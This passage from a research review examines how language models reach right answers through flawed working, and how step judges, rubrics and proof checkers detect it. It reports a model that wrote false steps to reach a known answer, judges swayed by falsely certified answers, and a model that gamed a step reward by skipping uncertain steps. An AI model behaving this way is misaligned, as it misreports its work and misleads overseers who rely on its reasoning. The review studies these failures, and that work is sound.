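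Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, used 386 of the same faults and got an apparently opposite result. They generated new tests that call the faulty methods directly, and ran them 258,372 times. In 54% of the runs the fault had a visible effect outside the method. In the rest they found no wrong state, and so no masking.

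Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts as visible. Abou Assi and colleagues relied on each test's own checks, which may cover only a small part of the result. Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything a method returns or changes outside itself, so a wrong value still counted as visible even if no test would have checked it.

The distance between the fault and the check also affects whether an error is masked. When Jahangirova and colleagues ran the whole Closure compiler and compared only its final output, 60 of 528 runs (11.4%) masked an error, though one fault accounts for 41 of the 60, so the percentage depends heavily on that fault. A smaller experiment by Abou Assi and colleagues, with nine faulty programs, is consistent with this. All 464 masked errors disappeared only after the faulty function had ended, and the path from the fault to the output tended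 to be longer in masked cases than in failures, with more conditions and remainder operations.

The choice of faults may explain some of the remaining difference. Developers usually run their existing tests before they release code, so a collection of faults that reached real projects probably contains few that made many tests fail. That would raise the 38.1-to-1 ratio. When Jahangirova and colleagues planted small changes in the corrected methods, just under 4% of the runs masked an error, compared with none for the real faults.

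These rates don't transfer directly to written mathematics. Final-answer grading resembles the whole-compiler experiment, since it checks one output at the end of a chain. But many derivations consist mainly of additions and multiplications, which mask errors far less often than conditions and remainders do. Both Defects4J studies also examined one fault at a time, so their figures cover masked errors but don't estimate how often two separate errors compensate for each other.

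## How often model solutions are right despite an error

Studies have found flawed working behind anywhere from 3% to 82% of models' right answers. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a flaw, which problems they chose and who checked the working. Cancelling errors probably account for only a small part of each figure.

| Source | Right answers examined | Who checked the working | Share with a flaw |
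|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 69 from a large reasoning model, competition problems | People | 2.9% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 from three frontier models, physics | People and models, with one author settling disputes | 15.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 25 and 27 from two very small models, competition problems | People | 16.0% and 25.9% |
| *FAPO* | Solutions from three models, training problems | A model | 20% to 40% |
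| Mang and colleagues | 403 from a small model, competition problems | People | 37.7% |
| Dziri and colleagues | One set of multiplications | Comparison with a known algorithm | 82.3% |

### Physics solutions from frontier models

The most useful recent data on strong models comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answer 79 physics questions once, with a written solution. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions in many subjects. The researchers kept only questions that needed several steps and had an exact answer, which makes lucky guesses less likely. They also corrected 14 of the 79 reference answers, because a wrong reference would count a sound solution as wrong and a flawed one that happened to match as right.

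Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those contained an error. That is 15.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 22%. The researchers then sorted the 24 by what the error did:

| Role of the error | Solutions | Share of the 154 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an exploratory branch, or repaired before the end | 8 | 5.2% | 2.7% to 9.9% |
| In a claim that the answer didn't need | 7 | 4.5% | 2.2% to 9.1% |
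| Numerical or algebraic, but the answer stayed the same | 7 | 4.5% | 2.2% to 9.1% |
| In the argument that supported the answer | 2 | 1.3% | 0.4% to 4.6% |

(These intervals treat the solutions as independent. Three solutions share each question, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.)

In one repaired case, a model wrote that a matrix had rank one. Several steps later it derived that the matrix was the identity, which has full rank, and continued to the right answer. The wave in the slab is an example from the second row, and the repeated wrong factor is from the third. The violin and the count of values below 14 make up the fourth.

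An answer doesn't depend on a repaired mistake or a side remark, so only the last two rows can contain accidentally correct solutions. These are at most 9 of the 154, or 5.8% (interval 3% to 11%). The other 83 solutions had errors and wrong answers. So of the 92 solutions with an error that could have affected the answer, at most 9, or about 10%, still reached the right one. This is a rough real-world value for m, the quantity needed for the difficulty estimates.

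The labels are a bigger worry than the sample size. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models labelled all 237 by debating them. Where both sets of labels existed, they disagreed about whether a solution contained an error 21% of the time, which is more than the 15.6% rate being measured. The lead author settled the disputes without seeing which side had proposed which label. Disputes were most common among the solutions judged right despite an error, where these rulings decided 16 of the 24 labels, compared with 26 of the other 213.

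The true rate could well be higher. The reference answers were available during labelling, and the researchers acknowledge that this could make subtle errors easier to miss when the answer was right.

### Six kinds of flaw

Mang and colleagues studied a much weaker model, with 4 billion parameters, which they had trained with a reward for right final answers. They collected four solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways in which flawed working can reach a right answer. Four annotators then classified the solutions and noted anything that the list didn't cover. The final version has six categories:

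| Category | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
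| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

The counts total 131. In 73 of these cases (the preconditions, overgeneralizations and assumptions), the typical fault is a missing check or proof, and the solution may contain no false statement.

The taxonomy has no separate category for cancelling errors. When the researchers used Gemini as an automatic judge, their instructions put "double errors canceling out" under outcome irrelevance, together with early rounding and sign errors in parts that don't matter. One symptom they list is two miscalculated numbers that add up to the correct value, as in the atlas problem. The human annotators worked from the taxonomy, so they may not have put every such case in the same category.

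Numerical coincidence also overlaps with masking. In an example from the instructions, a model calculates a probability as 9/20 when the correct value is 7/22. The question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way. Under the repair test this is a masked error, because adding the two numbers removes the difference.

The 15 cases of outcome irrelevance are therefore an unknown mixture of compensating, masked and irrelevant errors, and some of the 22 coincidences are probably masked errors. To estimate rates, we can use a separate table of human labels for the same model, which has 152 flawed solutions among 403 right answers (37.7%). The paper doesn't explain why there are 152 here rather than 131. If the 152 divide the same way as the 131, outcome irrelevance occurs in about 4% of right answers and numerical coincidence in about 6%.

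### Leading models on 32 selected questions

Mang and colleagues tested four leading 2025 models on a challenge set of 32 questions to see whether stronger models also reach right answers through flawed solutions. Annotators found flaws in the solutions behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers (14%), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 (30%), 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 (42%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%).

These numbers don't estimate how often the models' right answers are flawed in general, because the researchers picked questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound working. Valid derivations for these questions are therefore hard to find, at least for a small model.

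The samples are also small, so the 95% intervals are wide: about 5% to 31% for GPT-5 and 30% to 67% for o4-mini. Annotators sometimes struggled to assess o4-mini's working because it was so brief, which may have raised its rate.

Most of the failures the paper describes are gaps in an argument. On a question about two rectangles with four of their corners on a single line, all the models overlooked the different orders in which those corners could come. On another, Gemini and Claude saw a value recur and claimed without proof that the sequence was periodic. The closest to a calculation slip is a faulty change of variables by o4-mini. None of the failures described involves two errors that cancel.

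### The effect of the definition

Mang and colleagues print two solutions to the same question, and comparing them shows how much the definition matters. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds, the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. Every two rounds return a point to its original position, so it started at (−7, −1).

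The small model worked backwards, but it treated each of the three movements as a whole round. It therefore undid two rounds instead of six, and its answer was right only because both numbers are even. (With nine rounds the mistake would also have gone unnoticed, because the model would have undone three, and three and nine are both odd.)

Another version of the model, which the researchers had trained to produce better working, gave a valid derivation based on the fact that two rounds bring the point back. It then added an unnecessary check, which doesn't affect the derivation but gives the third point as (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). The fourth point is right, although it doesn't follow from (7, 1), so the check also contains a restoration error.

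Both solutions count as false positives in that study, although the first has a broken method and the second has a typo in an optional check. The better-trained version of Gemini made 118 errors of the second kind (outcome irrelevance), up from 67. The researchers attribute the increase to longer working, which leaves more room for small slips.

Wang and colleagues would probably have accepted the second solution under their rule about minor errors. They also accepted working in which the model corrects its own mistakes. Applying those rules to the physics solutions would exclude most or all of the repaired errors and probably the side remarks, cutting the rate from 15.6% to roughly 6%.

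We can adjust the small model's 37.7% in the opposite direction by applying Yeadon and colleagues' rule, which excludes missing proofs and checks. Leaving out the three categories that are mostly missing checks removes 73 of the 131 flaws. If the same proportion applies to the 152, the rate falls to 16.7%, close to the 15.6% for the physics solutions. The match is partly luck, because the models and problems are so different, but changing the definition alone can more than halve the rate.

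The rates from Wang and colleagues are less informative because the samples are small. The researchers used 90 problems from the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. One model, trained with a reward for right final answers, had a false positive rate of 25.9% (7 of 27 right answers), against 16.0% (4 of 25) for a differently trained model of the same size. They suggest that the reward caused the difference because it doesn't supervise the steps. That may be true, but a difference of three solutions is very weak evidence for it.

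Their lowest figure, 2 of 69, comes from a model that reasons at length before it writes its answer. In both flawed solutions, the long reasoning was right and the error appeared only in the final write-up. The annotators judged only the write-ups, and a large proportion of these omitted important details, so some errors may have been hidden.

Across the experiments, most false positives were logical errors, such as using a theorem where it doesn't apply or relying on an unjustified assumption. Calculation errors, the category that explicitly includes mistakes that cancel out, must therefore account for less than half.

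### Judges, answer formats and selection

Using a model to check the working can also raise the rate. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human labels for 859 right answers from the two versions of their small model. The annotators found flaws in 304 of them (35%) and Gemini found flaws in 388 (45%). The gap was widest on the easiest problems:

| Problem set | Right answers | Flawed, according to people | Flawed, according to Gemini |
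|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 40.8% | 50.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45.3% | 51.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 52.5% | 57.6% |

In the researchers' table, 93 of Gemini's 388 flags went to solutions that the annotators had accepted, though the researchers write that Gemini raises very few spurious flags. Some of those 93 flags may point to real flaws that the annotators missed. Even so, someone who relied on Gemini alone would have reported twice the rate that the human annotators did on MATH.

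The rate also seems to rise with difficulty, though not smoothly. In the human column, it is far lower on MATH, which consists of school competition problems, than on the olympiad problems. The AMC is easier than the AIME but has a slightly higher rate, although 71 right answers are too few to draw much from that difference. Wang and colleagues also found higher rates on harder problem sets. *FAPO* cites earlier studies, including ProcessBench, a test of how well models locate errors in solutions, for rates that reach 50% in some cases.

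The 20% to 40% range in *FAPO* also comes from a model judge, Qwen3-32B, and uses a broad definition that counts a right answer as flawed if any step is invalid. The judge's results agree fairly well with a small human check. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the judge reported flaws in 15.5% of right answers on one year's AIME and 10.9% on the next year's. People who read 20 right answers from each year found flaws in 4 and 1 of them, respectively, or 12.5% overall.

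On multiple-choice science questions, the same people found flaws in 10 of 20 solutions that reached the right answer. The answer format is a likely cause, since a random guess picks the right letter one time in four, but the subject and difficulty also changed.

How often right answers come with faulty working also depends on how researchers select solutions. Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the small model that Mang and colleagues trained on final answers got 57.9% of the problems right at least once. Only 26.7% of the problems had a right attempt whose working passed Gemini's check. More than half of the problems the model got right at least once therefore had no right attempt that passed, though the strictness of the check probably exaggerates the gap.

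### Silent corrections

Dziri and colleagues' figure of 82.3% is so high partly because they counted a wrong value anywhere in the working. Arcuschin and colleagues later searched for silent corrections in newer models' solutions, with largely negative results. The findings don't directly contradict each other, because the problems and models were different. But the 82.3% is a poor guide to how often today's models write a wrong value and then carry on with the right one.

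### Limits on cancelling errors and approximations

None of these studies counts compensating errors separately, but their data give rough upper limits. In the physics solutions, at most 9 of the 154 right answers (5.8%) could come from compensating errors, based on the last two rows of the table. Among the cases with published details, only the repeated wrong factor comes close to a cancelling pair, and a reviewer who counts it as one error would call it masked.

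The 5.8% isn't a strict upper limit, because Yeadon and colleagues labelled only the first error in each solution. A solution whose first error was a harmless side remark could have a cancelling pair later. Allowing for this raises the limit to all 24 solutions, or 15.6%. Later errors do occur in this group. The model that wrongly treated two values in the spectrum as identical then used an incorrect frequency, and the paper doesn't say whether the second error offset the first.

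For Mang and colleagues' small model, cancelling errors explain at most about 4% of right answers if annotators filed all such errors under outcome irrelevance, and at most about 11% if they filed some under numerical coincidence. The real rates are probably much lower, because both categories also contain masked errors, and many of the paper's examples are of other kinds.

A solution can contain two errors and still reach the right answer without the errors cancelling. In an example from *FAPO*, Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest element is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the question asks for the sum of the elements of A. Each element a of A is the largest element of 2^(a−1) sets, so A must be {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, and the sum is 55.

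The model wrongly subtracted 1 from each count. It then tried only sets of the form {1, 2, …, n}, found that none of them fitted, and guessed n = 10 anyway. The numbers from 1 to 10 happen to add up to 55, the right answer. Correcting only the count would leave the same unjustified set and the same sum, while correcting only the search would give no answer, because no set fits the wrong count.

A second example from the same paper is a restoration error. Llama 3.3 70B had to find k, and the correct equation is k³ − 6k² + 12k − 35 = 0. It wrote 24k instead of 12k, calculated that k = 5 doesn't satisfy its equation, and still gave the correct answer, 5.

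Approximation is just as hard to isolate. Mang and colleagues' instructions put early rounding under outcome irrelevance, while Wang and colleagues class the wrong decimal 3.31758 as a calculation error. Yeadon and colleagues excluded some cases from the start by rejecting answers that matched the reference only through excessive rounding. The upper limits above therefore cover masked approximations as well as cancelling errors. IneqMath's rates measure approximate working more directly, but they include solutions where the approximation did not affect the answer.

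If pairs of cancelling errors are as rare as estimated for ten additions, about one solution in 1,300, samples of this size would usually contain none. Annotators would have to read about 3,900 solutions and list every error in each to have a 95% chance of finding at least one pair.

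## Checking the written steps

The repair test needs a complete list of the errors in a solution. A step judge, meaning a person, program or model that checks the individual steps, can provide one, but comparing final answers can't. The easiest step judges to run are short programs that redo the arithmetic. They miss many errors, but they take so little effort that it makes sense to run them first. The strictest step judges are proof checkers.

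### Recomputing the arithmetic

A program can look for every equation between numbers and recompute both sides. In the atlas solution it rejects 6 × 14 = 86 and 8 × 7 = 54 and accepts 86 + 54 = 140, so it finds both compensating errors. In the divisibility example it rejects 60/15 = 2 but doesn't find the missing + 2, because 62 − 18 = 44 is true. A reviewer who repairs only the division gets 42, which doesn't match the reference answer. If the repair is valid and the reference answer is right, the solution must contain another error, so even an incomplete check can expose a cancellation.

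Sheng and colleagues use this kind of check as one of IneqMath's step judges. A language model extracts the equations that contain only numbers, leaving out symbolic algebra, inequalities and anything labelled approximate. The model then translates each equation into Python code, which evaluates both sides and allows a difference of up to about 0.01.

The checker has a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.98. This looks like a checker that finds nearly every error and raises many false alarms, but it is almost certainly the reverse. The figures make sense only if "positive" means a solution *without* arithmetic errors. Otherwise the checker would have flagged 86% of the solutions in this trial, when it flagged only 6.8% on average in the main results. The published percentages fit these counts:

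| Human label | Checker passed it | Checker flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| No arithmetic error | 46 | 1 |
| Arithmetic error | 22 | 10 |

The checker therefore caught only 10 of 32 flawed solutions. Changing the language model made little difference. By the same calculation, the best of the eight models the researchers tried caught 11 of 31. The true rate of arithmetic errors in IneqMath is probably well above 6.8%.

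Python does the sums correctly, so the errors come from extracting equations and translating them into code. One solution gave 0.4 + 0.0294 + 1.6 as 3.1294 instead of 2.0294, but it passed because the language model extracted only one equation, a true one from elsewhere in the solution. In an example the researchers use to illustrate the checker, the solution falsely claims that 3 + 27/27 + 2/3 = 4, but the generated code leaves out the 2/3 and confirms that 3 + 27/27 = 4.

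The tolerance can also hide errors. In the problem about sharing 182 sweets, 1/7 = 0.14 passes because the difference is below 0.01, and 182 × 0.14 = 25.48 is true. The checker skips "≈ 25", so it reports no errors in a solution whose answer should be 26. Comparing exact fractions would flag 1/7 = 0.14 as false.

### Identities, units and signs

A program can check an equation with letters in it by replacing the letters with random numbers. With x = 3 and y = 5, the false identity (x + y)² = x² + y² gives 64 on one side and 34 on the other. One mismatch disproves an identity, and a few matches are strong evidence for it. If the two sides are different polynomials of degree at most d, and the program picks each letter's value at random from N numbers, the sides match by chance with probability at most d/N. For degree 4 and a million numbers, that is 4 in a million.

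Computer algebra can go further than testing an identity with random numbers and prove it by simplifying the difference between the two sides to zero, but failing to simplify the difference doesn't prove that the sides differ. The random numbers also have to cover the cases that the problem allows. For example, testing √(x²) = x with only positive numbers would miss that it fails for every negative x.

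Checking units and signs requires knowing something about what a quantity means. Adding the length and width of a 2 m × 2 m square gives 4 metres, which can't be an area because area is measured in square metres. The curve x·e^(−x) lies between 0 and x when x is between 0 and 1, so the area under it over that interval must be between 0 and 1/2. These bounds rule out −0.264 and the wrong answer of 1 that passed the earlier sign check.

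| Error | Recomputing numbers | Random numbers for letters | Units, signs and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 14 = 86 and 8 × 7 = 54 | Finds both | No | No |
| 10 + 6 + 2 = 20 | Finds it | No | No |
| 16/64 = 1/4 by crossing out the 6s | No | Only if someone writes the rule with letters | No |
| Area of a 2 × 2 square as 2 + 2 | No | Only if someone writes the rule with letters | Finds it |
| (x + 1)e^(−x) as an antiderivative of x·e^(−x) | No | Finds it after differentiating | Finds it, because the antiderivative should increase |
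| Missing + 2 in the divisibility count | No | No | No |
| Missing half and missing second side of the sail | No | No | No |

Every written equation in the last two rows is true, but the equations don't answer the question. Detecting this requires a judge that understands the problem.

### Judging a step against its premises

The obvious way to use a language model as a judge is to show it the whole solution and ask whether the work is sound. When Sheng and colleagues tried this on IneqMath, the verdicts agreed poorly with human labels, which is why they built separate judges for separate kinds of flaw. Mukherjee and colleagues divide the work by step instead. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Their method then works as follows:

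1. A language model lists the premises of each step.
2. It checks the step by itself for calculation errors, and then checks whether the step follows from its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
3. A program follows the links and labels a valid step an accumulation error if it depends on a wrong one.

Checking each step against its premises improved the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. The method depends on finding all the premises, because a step can't be verified if one is missing. GPT-4o found 94% of them in primary-school problems and 90% in competition problems.

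Premise links are useful for finding cancelling errors because a correct total can't count in favour of the steps before it. In the atlas solution, the judge of step 1 sees the question and 6 × 14 = 86, but not the total of 140. The judge of step 2 doesn't see the total either. The reviewer should then receive both errors to repair, whereas a judge that stops at the first error would report only one.

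The reviewer can also use the links to identify irrelevant errors, because no chain of links connects them to the answer. Telling masked errors from compensating ones still requires recomputing. The missing + 2 is still hard to catch, because the judge has to realise that 62 and 18 aren't enough to determine the count.

Judging each step separately lets false alarms add up. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, it will flag about 22% of sound 12-step solutions. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models judge physics solutions one step at a time, with later steps hidden. Average balanced accuracy was 0.614, compared with 0.637 when the models saw whole solutions. One weak model flagged about 82% of the sound solutions. The models saw all the earlier steps, so the study didn't test premise links, but the same problem could arise with them.

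### What a reference answer does to a judge

In their main experiment, Yeadon and colleagues varied what they told the eight models about the right answer. Providing the reference answer and certifying it as correct raised average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Most of this gain came from solutions with wrong answers, so it does not show an equally large improvement in checking the reasoning. Recall (the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags) rose by 0.299 on those solutions. On the 24 solutions that had a right answer but contained an error, recall changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030).

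The reference did not detectably help the models flag the solutions that final-answer grading misses, even though the prompt included a warning that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The cases closest to cancelling errors were seven solutions whose numerical or algebraic errors left the answer unchanged. On average, the models flagged 57% of these without the reference and 55% with it.

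The researchers then tested seven of the models on the same solutions, changing only the certified answer. When they certified a solution's own wrong answer as correct, the flagging rate was 0.659 lower than with the true reference and 0.389 lower than with no reference. Without a reference, the models had located the exact first error in 177 cases. They passed 98 of these when given the false certificate and 2 when given the true reference.

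Reference answers also swayed stronger models. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions without a reference, but only 19% when the reference certified the wrong answer as correct. Certifying a wrong answer for a sound solution raised the flagging rate by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model marked a step in the middle of the working as wrong, although the researchers had labelled the reasoning sound.

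A right answer is evidence of sound working, and most of the right answers in this collection had no error, so the judges have a reasonable defence. But that evidence is the same for every right answer, so it can't help a judge pick out the ones with flawed working.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models incorrect student solutions and asked for the first wrong step. A full reference solution raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54% to 64% on primary-school problems and from 39% to 44% on competition problems. When asked to correct the student's work with the reference in view, Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the original mistake in place and added false steps later, apparently to reach the known answer, so the solution ended correctly despite its errors.

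A judge checking whether a right answer has sound working behind it should therefore not see the reference answer. A program can compare the final answers separately. Revealing the reference afterwards is risky too. When Yeadon and colleagues did this, the models flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had first passed, but only 18% of the right-answer solutions whose errors they had missed. The models also withdrew some correct flags, so an auditor should keep the first verdict. A correct reference is more useful for locating an error in a solution already known to be wrong.

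Careful readers often disagree about where the first error is. The pilot annotators agreed on the exact step 43% of the time and were within one step of each other 64% of the time. In the main study, the physicists and a separate pair of debating models chose the same step in 51% of the cases where both named one, compared with the 15% expected by chance. A judge that names a neighbouring step may have found the same mistake, so its description of the error matters more than the step number.

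### Rubrics and trivial faults

A marking scheme can give a judge something more specific to look for than "errors". Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each problem, designed to accept any valid method. They then trained a small model to score solutions against it. They compared this with a process reward model, a model trained to score reasoning steps on problems in general, and with a model that had only a general list of flaws:

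| Judge | F1 for detecting flawed right answers |
|---|---|
| Problem-specific rubric | 0.693 |
| General list of flaws | 0.549 |
| General process reward model | 0.381 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect judge would score 1. The advantage may not come entirely from the rubrics, because the rubric judge also learned from Gemini's scores, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Of the solutions that received full marks, 17.6% were still flawed.

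Many models that check solutions flag too many as flawed. *FAPO* tested models on solutions with right answers and found that several gave too much weight to trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but only 69.4% of its flags were correct. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters caught 91.0%, and 74.3% of its flags were correct.

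Over-flagging matters more when the target is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 right answers are accidentally correct, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the others. The judge raises 9 useful flags and 99 useless ones. The repair test can clear many of the useless flags, because a repair such as simplifying a fraction doesn't change any value.

### Step judges as training rewards

A judge accurate enough to audit solutions can also supply the reward in training. *FAPO* first trains a 4-billion-parameter judge, which gains a point for a correct verdict and loses one for an incorrect verdict. To discourage guessing, the training also deducts a fraction of a point when the judge correctly reports a flaw but names the wrong step, and it deducts more the further that step is from the right one. The trained judge caught 91.4% of solutions that reached the right answer through flawed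 steps, and 87.5% of its flags were correct. It did slightly better than the much larger model that supplied its training labels.

The judge then helps to set the reward for the model that solves problems. A sound solution with the right answer earns 1, a flawed one with the right answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. Because training compares each solution with its group's average, a reward of 0 can encourage or discourage. For two invented groups of eight solutions:

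| Stage | Sound | Flawed but right | Wrong | Average reward | Effect on the flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.5 | Makes them more likely |
| Late | 5 | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | Makes them less likely |

The effect reverses when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. This design is used because flawed solutions seem to help a weak model reach right answers at all, but hinder it later.

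A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0 on six benchmarks when trained with ordinary final-answer rewards and 54.8 when trained with the reward judge. On one year's AIME, Qwen3-32B rated 15.5% of the first version's right answers as flawed, compared with 7.1% of the second's. Qwen3-32B had also supplied the labels for training the reward judge, so the solver may partly have learned to satisfy Qwen3-32B's particular standards. Human readers found flaws in 15 of 60 right answers from the first version and 9 of 60 from the second, but a difference that small could be chance.

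Step rewards also create new ways to cheat. In another experiment from the same paper, the reward was the proportion of steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest.

Mang and colleagues trained a model using their rubric judge as the reward and compared it with a model trained on final answers. Invalid jumps to the right result fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. The fall may be overstated, because the count excludes solutions that got full marks on the rubric. The rubric-trained model had learned to earn those marks, so the count would miss any jumps that the rubric failed to penalise.

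Outcome-irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions. Part of the rise is probably because the rubric-trained model had more right answers: 457, compared with 403 for the other model, in the sample that people checked. If the larger sample had the same ratio, these errors increased by about 55% per right answer, compared with 76% in total.

Length could explain the rest, but only if much of the extra writing is off the path to the answer, because more steps on the path would also mean more wrong answers, which this count leaves out. The slip in the optional check of the reflection problem fits this account. The researchers also report that longer solutions were less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24), but harder problems could cause both the length and the failures. Alternatively, removing the jumps may have made smaller faults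 more noticeable to the judge. Comparing slips per step in solutions of similar length would help settle the question.

### Formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a theorem only if every inference follows from its axioms and earlier results. If someone enters the atlas solution line by line, Lean rejects 6 × 14 = 86. It also rejects 8 × 7 = 54, whatever the total comes to. Errors can't cancel in a proof that Lean accepts, because it doesn't accept either error. (Lean does let an author leave a gap or assume an extra axiom, but it can list these on request.)

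This protection covers only what someone enters into Lean. If a translator enters just the final claim, 6 × 14 + 8 × 7 = 140, Lean can prove it immediately without checking the 86 or the 54, which amounts to grading only the final answer again. To audit the derivation, the translator has to enter the model's own steps, and Mukherjee and colleagues note that translating ordinary mathematical writing into formal language is difficult.

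Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches the question. Its library's usual expression for a range of 60 whole numbers covers 0 to 59. Suppose a translator uses it for the integers from 1 to 60 in the divisibility example. The translation leaves out 60 and includes 0, but both are divisible by 2, 3 and 5, so the two mistakes cancel and the count is still 44. Lean would correctly certify the count for the wrong set of numbers. If the question asked about 1 to 61, the same mistranslation would cover 0 to 60 and give 45 instead of 44.

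The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far formal checking can scale. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than five years to read at ten seconds a line without a break. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). To trust the result, people didn't have to follow every line, but they did have to confirm that the final theorem and the definitions it uses state the Riemann hypothesis.

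## Detecting accidental correctness from final answers alone

A right final answer can't show whether its derivation was sound. In the divisibility example, a sound solution and one with two cancelling slips both reach 44.

Nusrat (2026) documents a case of cancelling errors in *MedPhysBench*, a benchmark of calculations that hospital physicists do. Its grader accepts a radiotherapy beam calibration within 0.5% of the reference. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, passed 7 of the 20 hardest calibrations, but 4 of those 7 solutions contained the same two errors. The model used a formula for continuous beams although the beam was pulsed, which made the dose too low, and it oversimplified a conversion for the beam's quality, which made the dose too high.

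Nusrat rebuilt both errors on ten public versions of the task. In one version, the wrong formula alone makes the dose 0.525% too low, and the faulty conversion alone makes it 0.75% to 0.98% too high. Together they make it 0.22% to 0.45% too high, which is within the tolerance, so with this tolerance they are compensating errors. In five of the other nine versions, the wrong formula alone stays within the tolerance, so the pair wouldn't count as compensating errors under the repair test.

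### Writing questions that expose slips

How much of an error reaches the final answer depends partly on the question. Here is a weak one:

> A submarine rises at 2.5 metres per minute for 7 minutes, then sinks at 3.4 metres per minute for 9 minutes. To the nearest metre, how far is it from its starting depth?

An object that rises 17.5 metres (7 × 2.5) and sinks 30.6 metres ends 13.1 metres below its starting depth, which rounds to 13. A model also gets 13 if it subtracts in the wrong order, calculates 7 × 2.5 as 17.2, or makes both distances 1 metre too long.

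We can rewrite the question in three steps. Asking for the change in height, with up as positive, exposes the wrong order of subtraction. Asking for the unrounded value exposes the 17.2. Asking for the total distance travelled as well exposes the two distances that are each 1 metre too long:

| What the question asks for | Right answer | Wrong order | 7 × 2.5 = 17.2 | Both distances 1 m too long |
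|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from start, nearest metre | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Change in height, nearest metre | −13 | 13 | −13 | −13 |
| Change in height, unrounded | −13.1 | 13.1 | −13.4 | −13.1 |
| Unrounded change and total distance | −13.1 and 48.1 | 13.1 and 48.1 | −13.4 and 47.8 | −13.1 and 50.1 |

Asking for the total distance helps because the two slips cancel in a difference but add up in a sum. An extra quantity is useful only if the slips affect it in a different proportion, so also asking for the change in feet would not help. Even the last version misses some errors. For example, if a model works out 7 × 2.5 as 14 + 3 = 17.5, both reported values are still right.

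Each of these changes has a drawback. If the answer is signed, a sound solution that uses the opposite sign convention will fail. The answer key in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) lists legitimate alternatives for this reason. For the submarine, however, accepting both −13.1 and 13.1 would let the wrong order of subtraction pass again, so it is better to state the convention in the question.

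Exact forms are harder to grade. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review answers that graders had marked wrong. One benchmark's scorer gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Across three benchmarks, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures to the grader or the question, and the other four to the model.

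Asking for several linked quantities makes a solver more likely to fail because of mistakes unrelated to reasoning. The environmental-science benchmark gives credit only if every requested quantity is right. If a solver that reasons correctly has a 2% chance of a typing or unit mistake in each of four quantities, it will fail about 8% of the time.

Asking for a named intermediate result is the most direct way to expose cancelling slips, but it can penalise other valid methods. In the divisibility problem, a designer could ask for the total of the overlaps, which is 20. But a solver can get the answer without the overlaps by counting the numbers that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which is 60 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 16, and subtracting that from 60.

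Question writers should also choose numbers that give varied answers. Nusrat found that a model could pass 29% of the questions on the hardest beam calibrations by giving the same answer every time, but at most 8% in any other group.

### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance has to be wide enough for a sound solution with ordinary rounding, and narrow enough to reject the approximations that the designer cares about. Nusrat worked out the lower limit from the questions themselves:

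1. Change every decimal input at random by up to 0.05%, 20 times per question, and record the largest change in the answer.
2. Find the change that covers 99% of the questions.
3. Add the effect of rounding the final answer.
4. Choose the tightest tolerance from a short list (0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5%) that covers the total.

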